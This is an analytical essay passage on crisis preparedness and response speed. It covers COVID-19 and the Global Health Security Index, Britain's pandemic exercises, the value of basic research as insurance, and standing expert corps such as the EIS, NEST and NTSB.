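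The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a rough test. The bank disclosed large losses on 8 March, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on Friday 10 March. By Sunday evening the government had guaranteed all its deposits, and the Fed had announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which would lend to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds. The programme valued those bonds at face value, though rising interest rates had reduced their market price. By Wednesday banks had borrowed about $12 billion.

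Officials therefore needed four days to decide and at most three to start lending. They relied on familiar legal powers and Treasury backing. J. Nellie Liang, who had worked on *First responders*, was by then a senior Treasury official. But the speed alone doesn't show that the book or the catalogue helped, because the Fed had created its first dealer facility over a weekend in March 2008, before either existed.

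Silicon Valley Bank was also unprepared to borrow. The Fed's review of its failure, published that April, found that the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the discount window in 2022 and had little collateral in place there. When the run came, it could not move enough collateral in time to borrow what it needed.

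## Do better-prepared countries and fields always respond faster?

The COVID-19 vaccines and the Fed's lending programmes are well known partly because they were fast, so studying the preparation behind them can show how preparation saves time but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### The trouble with studying successes

Social scientists call this problem selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they turned out and then looking for a cause they share. Suppose a researcher finds 12 fast crisis responses, 10 of which had years of preparation behind them. The researcher can't tell whether preparation made a difference without also counting the slow responses. If there were 48 slow responses, and 40 of them had just as much preparation, then 10 of the 50 prepared responses were fast, and so were 2 of the 10 unprepared ones. That is a fifth of each group,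 so preparation made no difference in this example.

The table sorts some well-documented cases by how much relevant preparation existed and how quickly the response came.

| | Fast response | Slow response, or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much preparation | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine; Britain's RECOVERY drug trial; South Korea's COVID-19 tests | HIV vaccine; US standby vaccine factories; US COVID-19 tests |
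| Little preparation | The Fed's facility for Paycheck Protection loans; Britain's COVID-19 infection survey | South Korea's MERS tests in 2015; Britain's mass testing and contact tracing in 2020 |

Both well-prepared and poorly prepared countries and fields have responded quickly in some cases and slowly in others. The two fast responses with little preparation, by the Fed and Britain's Office for National Statistics, had no template to follow. But both institutions employed people who did similar work every day, which makes their speed less surprising.

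To learn how common each combination is, we need a large group of cases that nobody chose for their results. COVID-19 provided one because it reached nearly every country within months, just after researchers had graded them all on their readiness.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index on 24 October 2019. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions about prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure. The average score was 40.2, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) stressed that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first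 with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. Both had far higher COVID-19 death rates in 2020 than South Korea, which ranked ninth.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues tested the Index most thoroughly in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*Lancet*, 2022). They estimated infections per person and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, using models because official counts miss many cases. They first adjusted for things governments can't readily change, such as age, altitude, season and national income, and for some health risks such as obesity. Then they tested nearly 30 other measures one at a time, including the Index, its components and the World Health Organization's own assessments of readiness.

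None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Trust in government accounted for 7.4% of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in other people for 16.5%. If the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government about 13%. But neither kind of trust predicted the share of infected people who died, and age was by far the most important factor there. Trust in other people also tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, so it's hard to tell which of the three matters.

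Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores and did fairly well on both outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues conclude that a high score was neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

These outcomes measure harm, though, and a country can respond quickly and still suffer badly. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, measured speed more directly by counting the days from 31 December 2019 until each country detected its first case. They included the 26 countries that had detected a case imported from China by 20 February. The median was 26 days in the best-prepared group, 30 in the middle group and 27 in the least prepared. With Nepal excluded as an outlier, the likely volume of infected travellers arriving from China explained 63% of the variation, and the Index explained very little more.

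This is weaker evidence against preparation than it seems. The least-prepared group contained only two countries, and nobody knows when the first infected traveller reached each country. A country that found its first case on day 40 may have been slow to detect it or may not have had any cases until then.

### Was the comparison fair?

A country with good laboratories and death records finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, which makes it look worse. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. Rich countries also have older populations, and the virus reached many of them early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger European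 Union countries and Britain, higher preparedness scores were associated with higher death rates early in the pandemic but with lower ones by July 2021.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both age and unreported deaths. For each of 183 countries, they divided the estimated number of deaths above normal by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. Before the age correction, Index scores had a weak positive correlation with deaths (0.11). Afterwards the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. After accounting for income, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, and the average ratio worldwide was 1.79.

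This result has two weaknesses. It disappeared when the team used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Isaac also works for NTI, which helps produce the Index. Age and missing deaths don't explain the *Lancet* result, since Bollyky and colleagues had corrected for both and used estimates from the same institute. The two teams differed in the outcomes they chose, the edition of the Index and the other factors they adjusted for, and because the finding depends on such choices, neither result is very secure.

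Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. This avoided much of the modelling but left a small sample that excludes most poor countries. Countries with higher Index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. High scores may therefore mostly reflect wealth and good governance.

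The components of the Index show the same pattern. The table gives the correlation between some of them and the age-adjusted death ratio in the 2023 study. A negative number means that countries with more of that capacity tended to have fewer deaths.

| Component of the Index | Correlation with deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
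| Emergency plans | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The last three relationships are too weak to distinguish from none, and they involve the components closest to what people usually mean by crisis preparedness. But the Index relies on public information, which can show that a government held an exercise but seldom whether anyone acted on it, so these results don't show that exercises and epidemiologists are useless.

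### What Britain practised and didn't finish

Heather Hallett chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel evidence about what officials did after their exercises. Her *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, was written for influenza, and had never been updated. It treated a large outbreak as unavoidable and concentrated on coping with the casualties. Ministers abandoned it almost at once in 2020. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that lockdown was an improvised measure, with no guidelines on when to use it.

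Yet British officials had rehearsed for a disease quite similar to COVID-19. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 cases with 650 contacts. Participants discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it left some unfinished, including the briefing paper and the quarantine comparison.

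In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. They concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to fix the problems. But the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and by January 2020 its work was two years behind schedule, partly because staff had moved to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. It had finished a draft emergency law and some work on handling large numbers of deaths, but not the plans for expanding health and social care.

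Hallett believes Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons of its exercises. That is convincing for Alice, whose unfinished actions included what Britain lacked in 2020, but less so for Cygnus. Cygnus started in week seven of a simulated outbreak, so it gave nobody practice at stopping one, and no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Finishing the Cygnus work would probably have helped hospitals and care homes more than it would have sped up testing.

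Britain responded to Covid-19 quickly in some areas and slowly in others. Research staff already working in its hospitals helped the RECOVERY trial start quickly, but officials had designed the testing system for a few hundred cases. A single national preparedness score averages over such differences.

### South Korea after MERS and Taiwan after SARS

South Korea had been slow to expand MERS testing in 2015. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that the country's disease control agency at first did all the testing itself. The agency added 17 local government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, by which time the number of patients was already falling.

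After that outbreak, South Korea passed a law allowing emergency use of unapproved tests. In January 2020, soon after the new virus's genome became public, officials began working with manufacturers on test kits. The country confirmed its first case on 20 January and had authorised kits in use by 4 February, 15 days later, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. (*COVID-19 in South Korea* dates the first approval to 7 February.) Testing capacity passed 15,000 a day in February. *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* notes that regulators approved the kits without clinical validation, so some of the speed came from accepting risk.

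The United States also authorised a COVID-19 test on 4 February. But many state laboratories couldn't get reliable results from the government's kits, and until 29 February regulators didn't let qualified laboratories use their own tests while awaiting authorisation. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) traces the difference to the origins of the two countries' emergency laws. The American law followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and was mainly meant to get drugs and vaccines to people after an attack, while the Korean law was built around testing. South Korea was slower with vaccines, and began vaccinating more than two months after the United States.

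Kim's explanation is plausible but incomplete. South Korea had few cases in 2020, so it had less reason to hurry with vaccines, and the United States had paid for doses far in advance. Faulty test kits would have delayed American testing under any law. Still, the comparison shows that two well-prepared countries can each be fast at one task and slow at another.

Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics after SARS hit it in 2003. On 31 December 2019, the day the World Health Organization learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. Taiwan activated its epidemic command structure on 20 January, a day before its first confirmed case. It combined early travel restrictions with testing and quarantine, and reported only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Bollyky and colleagues found that Taiwan did well at preventing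 infections up to September 2021, but that an unusually high share of infected people died.

People study South Korea and Taiwan because they did well, so Canada is a useful check. SARS killed 44 people there in 2003, and an official inquiry followed, yet Canada had more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. A recent outbreak gives a country a reason to prepare, but it doesn't ensure that the preparation lasts. Taiwan also had the advantage of being an island. Experience may change the public as well as the government. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* cites a poll in which South Koreans reported following health advice more closely in 2020 than during MERS.

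### Vaccines that waited and a vaccine that never came

A well-prepared scientific field can also be slow. When American officials announced in 1984 that researchers had found the virus that causes AIDS, they hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later, there is no approved HIV vaccine. The best result in a large trial came from Thailand in 2009, when a combination of two vaccines reduced infections by about 31%, too little to justify its use. The field had plenty of money, skilled people and a permanent trial network, but lacked a way to make the body produce antibodies that work against such a fast-changing virus.

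In 2005, Canadian government scientists and their colleagues reported that a single injection of an experimental Ebola vaccine protected monkeys completely. Ebola outbreaks were rare, small and in poor countries, so companies saw little profit in paying for human trials. Nobody had tested the vaccine in people when the largest Ebola epidemic on record began in West Africa.

Progress was then very quick. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in August 2014, and within days Canada offered the WHO up to 1,000 doses from a batch it had commissioned earlier for human trials. The first volunteers received the vaccine in October. In March 2015 researchers in Guinea began a trial in which they vaccinated the contacts of each new patient either at once or after three weeks. By the end of July they had strong evidence that the vaccine worked. Nobody in the groups vaccinated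 at once developed Ebola from the tenth day onwards, compared with 16 people in the groups that waited.

The vaccine went nine years without a human trial, then took less than a year to go from the declaration to evidence that it worked. The early research was clearly valuable, since no one could also have designed the vaccine and tested it in monkeys in that time. But the epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, was already fading when the Guinea trial began. Researchers could have done the first safety trials, which need only healthy volunteers, at any time after 2005. That might have let the Guinea trial start several months earlier, when the epidemic was near its peak.

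### Which preparation predicts speed?

The best predictor of speed seems to be whether people had already practised the particular task the crisis required and had permission to begin. South Korea's test makers and Britain's research nurses met both conditions, but Britain's contact tracers did not. General readiness, as measured by national scores, probably goes with fewer deaths, though wealth and competent government may explain much of that link. There is hardly any evidence that general readiness makes countries respond faster.

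Comparisons within one country are the most persuasive evidence that practice at the particular task matters. South Korea was roughly as rich and as well governed in 2015 as in 2020, so wealth and governance can't explain why its testing improved so much. Nor can they explain why Britain started drug trials quickly but expanded testing slowly in the same spring. But there are only a few such comparisons, and people noticed them because the contrasts were striking, which is a milder form of selection on the outcome.

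HIV also shows that the rule applies only when people know how to overcome the main obstacle. That is often hard to judge beforehand, as officials discovered in 1984. A fairer test would list the tasks a crisis is likely to require, rate each country's readiness for each one in advance, and then measure how long each task took when the crisis came. The Index rated countries in advance, but on broad capacities rather than specific tasks, and most later studies counted infections and deaths instead of measuring response times.

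## What is undirected basic research worth as insurance against unknown emergencies?

People can practise a task only if they know that a crisis will require it. For emergencies nobody has thought of, a common proposal is to fund a wide range of basic research, which aims to understand something rather than make a product, and let scientists choose most of the topics. Some of the results may help in a later crisis. It's easy to find examples of research that has helped in this way, but much harder to estimate what such research is worth.

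### The argument for funding it

The argument for basic research as insurance has three premises. First, nobody can foresee emergencies in detail. A government can expect another pandemic without knowing which virus will cause it. Second, some knowledge takes longer to produce than a crisis lasts, so funding it after the crisis starts is too late. Third, research across many fields makes it more likely that the needed knowledge already exists.

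Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made an early case for undirected research in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He pointed out that radio depended on the physicists James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who weren't trying to invent it, and accepted that much research driven by curiosity would never be useful. Flexner's argument was about progress in general, while Vannevar Bush, who led American civilian research for the military in the Second World War, came closer to the idea of insurance. Bush's 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, noted that most wartime uses of technology relied on basic knowledge from before the war, according to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021). Bush called this stock of discoveries a "backlog", as R Street Institute's *The Auspicious History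 — and Future — of Basic Science Research* recounts.

The last premise is partly arithmetic. If 20 fields each have an independent 5% chance of containing the needed piece, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. But most remedies need several pieces, as the mRNA vaccines did when they used four older inventions. If each of four pieces had an independent 64% chance of existing, all four would exist only about 17% of the time. The value of research in one field therefore depends on what researchers in other fields have already found.

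### What wartime research could and couldn't create

The premise that some knowledge takes too long to acquire is the easiest to check against history. Bush's agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, spent about $536 million during the war, mostly on applied research. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) explains the agency's priorities by quoting Bush's deputy, James Conant, who wrote that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". The table compares how much was known at the start of five of the agency's programmes with what they achieved.

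| Programme | Known at the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar | How to send radio waves and detect their reflections | Test sets within months, then wide use in the war |
| Natural penicillin | The drug and how to purify it | Mass production during the war |
| Synthetic penicillin | The drug, but not its molecular structure | Failure during the war |
| New malaria drugs | Older drugs with unpleasant side effects | Chloroquine, too late for the war |
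| Atomic bomb | Nuclear fission, discovered in 1938–39 | A working bomb after five years |

The agency did well when the main difficulty was engineering or production. Its attempts to create new drugs came too late for the war, although its work on synthetic penicillin helped chemists make useful drugs in the 1950s. The main exception is the atomic bomb, for which the agency paid for basic research on fission from 1940 and backed five methods of making the explosive material because nobody knew which would work. But the bomb was ready only a few weeks before the war ended, so it too would have come too late in a shorter war.

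Research during a crisis can therefore produce new knowledge if the crisis is long and researchers already know roughly what they are looking for. Both conditions held for fission, but a bank run moves too fast for such research to help much.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a more precise way to describe the benefit of preparing for something that may never happen. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separately showed that an irreversible decision has an easily overlooked disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on what people learn later.

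Suppose a government can build a dam worth $60 million, but doing so would destroy a valley. The intact valley is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing. A government that has to decide today should build the dam, since the valley is worth only $50 million on average. But if it can wait a year and find out, it will keep the valley half the time and build the dam the other half, for an average of $80 million. The ability to wait is therefore worth $20 million, less whatever the delay costs, and the government gives up this option value if it builds at once.

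A field of research can disappear in a similar way. If its specialists retire without training successors and their laboratories throw out the samples, rebuilding it may take a decade. Keeping a few groups at work makes it possible to expand the field when someone needs it.

But money spent on research can't be recovered either, and a government that waits may learn which field matters. Waiting makes sense if researchers could do the work quickly once the need was clear. Option value is therefore a good argument for paying early for slow research, such as working out how a family of viruses enters cells, but not for work that a well-funded laboratory could do in a few weeks.

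### A rough estimate of the value

A simple formula shows what the value depends on:

Yearly value = chance of an emergency that year × chance that the research proves relevant × months saved × value of a month

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a major emergency each year and a 5% chance that a particular body of research would help with it. If the research did help, it would save six months, each worth $100 billion. The research would then be worth 0.02 × 0.05 × 6 × $100 billion, or $0.6 billion a year.

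Knowledge lasts for more than a year but loses value as methods change and people forget. If it loses a fixed share of its value every year, its total value is the first year's value divided by that share. The table varies this share and the chance of relevance, and keeps the other numbers the same. It leaves out interest and any delay before anyone can use the results.

| Chance of relevance | Value in the first year ($ billion) | Total value with 5% decay a year ($ billion) | Total value with 20% decay a year ($ billion) |
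| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 12 | 3 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 48 | 12 |

The estimates range from $0.6 billion to $48 billion. The chance that today's research will be relevant to future emergencies is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody knows what those emergencies will be.

The value of getting a remedy a month earlier is somewhat easier to estimate. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion in economic and health losses through 2021, or about $700 billion a month over the 22 months from March 2020. The $100 billion in the example is therefore low for a crisis as bad as COVID-19, though a remedy that arrives a month earlier doesn't prevent all of a month's losses.

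The formula can also test large claims. Barney Graham, whose laboratory helped design the COVID-19 vaccines, thinks a few billion dollars a year of additional basic research could prevent a thousand times as much loss, according to Scientific American's *For Billion-Dollar COVID Vaccines, Basic Government-Funded Science Laid the Groundwork*. If the country spent $3 billion a year and one such emergency occurred every 50 years, it would spend $150 billion per emergency. Even if the research prevented the entire $16 trillion loss, the return would be about 100 times the spending. Counting losses in other countries would raise the return, and even a fivefold return would be excellent.

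A whole research budget is harder to justify as insurance alone. NIH's budget was about $40 billion in 2019. With the other numbers unchanged, a year of its research would need about a 17% chance of saving six months in the next emergency to be worth that much at 5% decay, and a 67% chance at 20% decay. But NIH research also leads to ordinary treatments, so its insurance value only has to justify part of the cost.

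### From hot springs to COVID-19 tests

The standard laboratory test for COVID-19 depends on an enzyme from bacteria that live in hot springs. The test uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. In each cycle, a machine heats the sample to separate the two strands of DNA, then cools it so an enzyme can copy them. Kary Mullis invented the method in 1983 at Cetus, a California biotechnology company. The heat destroyed the enzyme Cetus first used, so someone had to add more in every cycle.

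The solution came from *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze had found in Yellowstone National Park in the 1960s. Brock was studying how organisms live in very hot water and had no medical use in mind. He put the bacterium in a public culture collection, which kept it available for later use at very little cost. Other researchers isolated its heat-stable enzyme in 1976, and Cetus adopted the enzyme in the 1980s. A machine could then run the whole process unattended.

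Brock's discovery is a very clear example of curiosity-driven research proving useful. But the formula counts only the months it saved in 2020, and that number may be close to zero. Other microbes from hot places have similar enzymes, so if Brock had studied something else, somebody would very probably have found one in the following 50 years. The discovery mostly sped up biology and medicine in the 1980s and 1990s.

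Because laboratories already used PCR every day for these purposes, they had machines, suppliers and trained staff when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and nobody had to maintain the method just for emergencies.

### Counting the failures too

People retell the hot springs story because it ended well, and few remember the bacterial research that led to nothing useful. To find out how often basic research proves useful, someone has to start with all the grants and track what came of each.

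In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) linked NIH grants, which mostly support basic research, to the papers that acknowledged them. They then looked for company patents from 1980 to 2012 that cited those papers. This let them count benefits for research on any disease, after any delay.

Azoulay and colleagues also had to account for the possibility that NIH gives more money to fields that are about to succeed anyway. Reviewers score each application, and each NIH institute funds applications in order of score until its money runs out. Whether an application falls just above or just below that cutoff is largely luck. They therefore compared research areas where unexpectedly many applications near the cutoff were funded with areas where few were.

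An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The true number of extra patents could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to five. A simpler comparison of all changes in funding gave 3.2 with a much smaller margin of error, but it does less to rule out the possibility that NIH funded areas already likely to produce patents.

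Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This is good evidence that the uses of research are hard to predict, and that judging a grant only by its stated purpose misses much of its value. Controlling for differences between research areas barely changed the results. Azoulay and colleagues suggest this may be because NIH can't tell in advance which areas have the most potential.

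Still, a patent isn't a remedy, and most patents are worth little. All of these benefits were within medicine, so they don't show whether biology helps in a financial crisis. The researchers also didn't measure whether any of the patents made a crisis response faster. Their results support the idea that broad research has unexpected uses, but don't provide the chance of relevance used in the formula.

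### Why scientists can't easily switch fields

If scientists could move quickly to any new problem, governments would have less need to fund many fields in advance, because they could wait for an emergency and then pay the best researchers to work on it. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested how well researchers do when they change direction.

The researchers analysed about 26 million papers and 1.7 million American patents. For each paper, they compared the mix of journals it cited with the mix its authors had cited in their recent work, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). They then checked whether the paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. For patents, they used technology categories instead of journals.

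| How far the researchers moved | Papers among the top 5% | Patents among the top 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least | About 7% | About 8% |
| Most | About 2% | About 4% |

The researchers call this decline the pivot penalty, and found that it grew over five decades. It also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020. COVID-19 papers attracted a lot of attention overall, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse than the rest.

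Hill and colleagues tried to test whether changing direction itself causes the penalty, or whether researchers tend to move when their work is already going badly. They studied people who had relied on a paper that was unexpectedly retracted, which gave them a reason to change direction that had little to do with their own ability. These researchers suffered a penalty too.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of an earlier version raised other possible explanations, such as changing journal preferences and the timing of rewards, and questioned measuring moves by journal rather than by field. A more serious problem for judging crisis research is that citations don't measure usefulness, since a hospital may learn what it needs from a paper that few scientists cite.

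Even so, a penalty this large makes it risky to rely on moving scientists after an emergency starts. It also suggests that broad funding is valuable partly because it keeps some experts close to whatever problem arises. Graham's laboratory was working on Nipah in January 2020, but it could switch to the new virus quickly because it had studied other coronaviruses for years. The general shift to COVID-19 produced over 130,000 academic articles by April 2021. But Gross and Sampat point to many overlapping trials of a single drug, hydroxychloroquine, as a sign of poor coordination.

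### Would directed research buy more?

The money for undirected research could instead pay for work on a known threat. Suppose undirected research has a 5% chance of helping in any emergency, while a directed programme that costs the same has a 50% chance of helping, but only in the kind of emergency it was designed for. If both would save the same amount of time when they help, the directed programme is worth more whenever its target accounts for more than 10% of the total risk.

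Dangerous influenza strains and coronaviruses plausibly pass that test for pandemics, so directed research on them is probably the better use of money. The case for undirected research is strongest for risks that are missing from a list of the obvious threats. The size of those risks depends on how well people can make such lists, and there is reason for some modesty about that, since Britain's pandemic plans were for influenza when the coronavirus arrived in 2020.

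The comparison is complicated because much of the research people cite as undirected had a practical goal, though not the one it became famous for. Graham wanted a vaccine against a childhood infection, and Drew Weissman, who worked with Katalin Karikó on modified mRNA, wanted one against HIV. According to the Simons Foundation's *Scabs and Failure*, the unsuccessful search for an HIV vaccine has cost about $20 billion, but it produced most of the technology for COVID-19 vaccines that use a harmless virus as a carrier, along with laboratory methods that researchers quickly applied to the new disease. The article belongs to a series promoting basic science, so its publisher has an interest in finding such benefits, but the link between HIV and COVID-19 vaccine research is well documented.

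These cases are better evidence for working on many hard problems than for leaving scientists free of practical goals. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports on a related study by Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, which found that basic and applied NIH grants did not differ significantly in how often they helped generate patents. The variety of problems scientists work on may therefore matter more than whether funders call the work basic.

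Gross and Sampat think the most important open question is whether there is any reliable way to choose which fields to fund for unpredictable emergencies. They also recommend investing in people and institutions across many fields, which makes sense if there is no reliable way to choose.

### The work that funders passed over

Even a large and varied research budget can leave the right work unfunded. In 1989, Karikó wrote her first NIH proposal to use mRNA as a treatment. NIH and other funders kept rejecting her proposals, and in the 1990s the University of Pennsylvania demoted her and took her off the path to a permanent post. She later told Scientific American that the experiments kept improving, "but I never get any money for the work".

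The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined why mRNA vaccines took so long. Leading journals rejected Karikó and Weissman's crucial 2005 paper as only an incremental improvement. Their university later licensed the patents to a small laboratory supplier, Cellscript, for $300,000. Karikó says Moderna and BioNTech each then paid Cellscript $75 million for the rights.

Other researchers working on technologies that later became COVID-19 vaccines had similar trouble. In 2005 a dean at Duke University refused Eli Gilboa further funding, though Gilboa had used mRNA to treat tumours in mice. At Crucell, a company later bought by Johnson & Johnson, Jaap Goudsmit hid work on carrier viruses from managers by labelling the notebooks "Assay Validations".

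The think tank concludes that a lack of money, rather than any fundamental scientific barrier, was the main obstacle to mRNA vaccines, since companies solved many of the remaining problems within months once the pandemic brought in funding. That seems only partly right, because companies solved manufacturing problems quickly in 2020 only after other researchers had spent years improving the fatty particles and stabilising the spike protein. More money for Karikó in the 1990s might have brought about the 2005 discovery several years earlier without speeding up that other work.

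The reviewers also had some reason for doubt, since DNA vaccines had disappointed and RNA was fragile. The think tank itself calls their doubts arguably reasonable given what people knew. Peer review may also be poor at deciding between proposals of similar quality. Among 8,704 grants that NIH funded near the cutoff, Azoulay and colleagues found no significant link between an application's rank and how many papers or patents it led to. A study of all funded grants did find that better scores went with better results, so reviewers can probably tell strong proposals from weak ones but not rank the ones in between.

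If reviewers can't reliably pick the right project, it helps to have several funders who choose in different ways. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, started backing mRNA vaccines in 2010 through a directed programme called ADEPT. Its leader, Dan Wattendorf, consulted industry experts, most of whom were sceptical. A funder that needed their agreement would probably have turned the idea down again.

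## What does a standing corps of trained experts add in an emergency?

Scientists who change fields in an emergency tend to do worse work than those already close to the problem, and people with no relevant training are even less prepared. Suppose it takes two years to train an outbreak investigator, and the worst of an epidemic lasts three months. A government that starts recruiting on the first day will finish training its first class 21 months after the worst is over.

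Trainees can be useful before they finish training, and some tasks, such as phoning the contacts of infected people, take only days to learn. A government can also hire people who already have the skill, but it must first find them, vet them, agree on terms and get officials to trust them. With a standing corps, the government has done all of this before the emergency.

### Disease detectives, nuclear responders and crash investigators

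The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) is a two-year training programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. It began in 1951, during the Korean War, partly as a defence against biological attack. The CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) counts 95 officers, mostly doctors, veterinarians and scientists with doctorates. They learn on the job, 53 of them at the CDC and nearly all the others at state and local health departments. In the 2025 fiscal year they helped investigate measles in Texas, severe reactions to an injected antibiotic in Alabama, and guests' possible exposure to rabies from bats at a Wyoming lodge.

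The programme also has 4,175 alumni, including more than a third of current state epidemiologists. If a tenth of the alumni could return for a few months, they would outnumber the current officers by more than four to one. In a national epidemic, though, many would already be busy in their own states.

In 1974 someone threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the government paid $200,000. Scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories set out for the city but never entered it because of missed flights and faulty equipment, according to WGCU's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024). The threat was a hoax, but the failed response appalled President Gerald Ford, and six months later the government created the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST). The scientists sent to Boston were already experts, but they lacked transport, working equipment and practice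 at deploying together.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), most of whose members have other government jobs and train for emergencies alongside them. According to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024), the team has about 305 regional first responders. These responders normally deploy in groups of eight and must be ready to leave within two hours of a call, or four outside working hours. NEST helped measure radiation after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Most calls involve less serious incidents. For example, one team traced a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park to someone who had urinated there after a medical scan.

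The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, including every civil aviation accident in the United States. Its specialists take turns on a "go team", and those on duty must be reachable 24 hours a day. In 2007 a team set off within two hours, according to AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007). Each investigator leads a group on one subject, such as engines or weather. Airlines, manufacturers and unions supply most of the other members, so the small agency can draw on people who know the aircraft well. These organisations have an interest in the outcome, so the NTSB's own staff do the final analysis. A go team arrives too late to prevent the crash and mainly collects evidence before it disappears. The full investigation usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

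| Corps | Size | Normal work | Time to deploy | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EIS | 95 officers (February 2026) | Outbreaks, disease monitoring, data analysis | One to three days in 1955 | Perhaps $14 million |
| NEST | About 305 regional responders (2024), plus other teams | Other government jobs; radiation checks at big events | Two to four hours | $268 million for all of NEST (2026) |
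| NTSB | 416 staff (September 2025) | More than 1,300 new domestic cases a year | Two hours in 2007 | $145 million for the whole agency |

The EIS cost is a rough guess that assumes $150,000 per officer for pay, benefits and travel. NEST costs far more, partly because it needs aircraft, radiation detectors and secure buildings. The NTSB spends about 74% of its budget on staff.

### How the corps handled the Cutter incident

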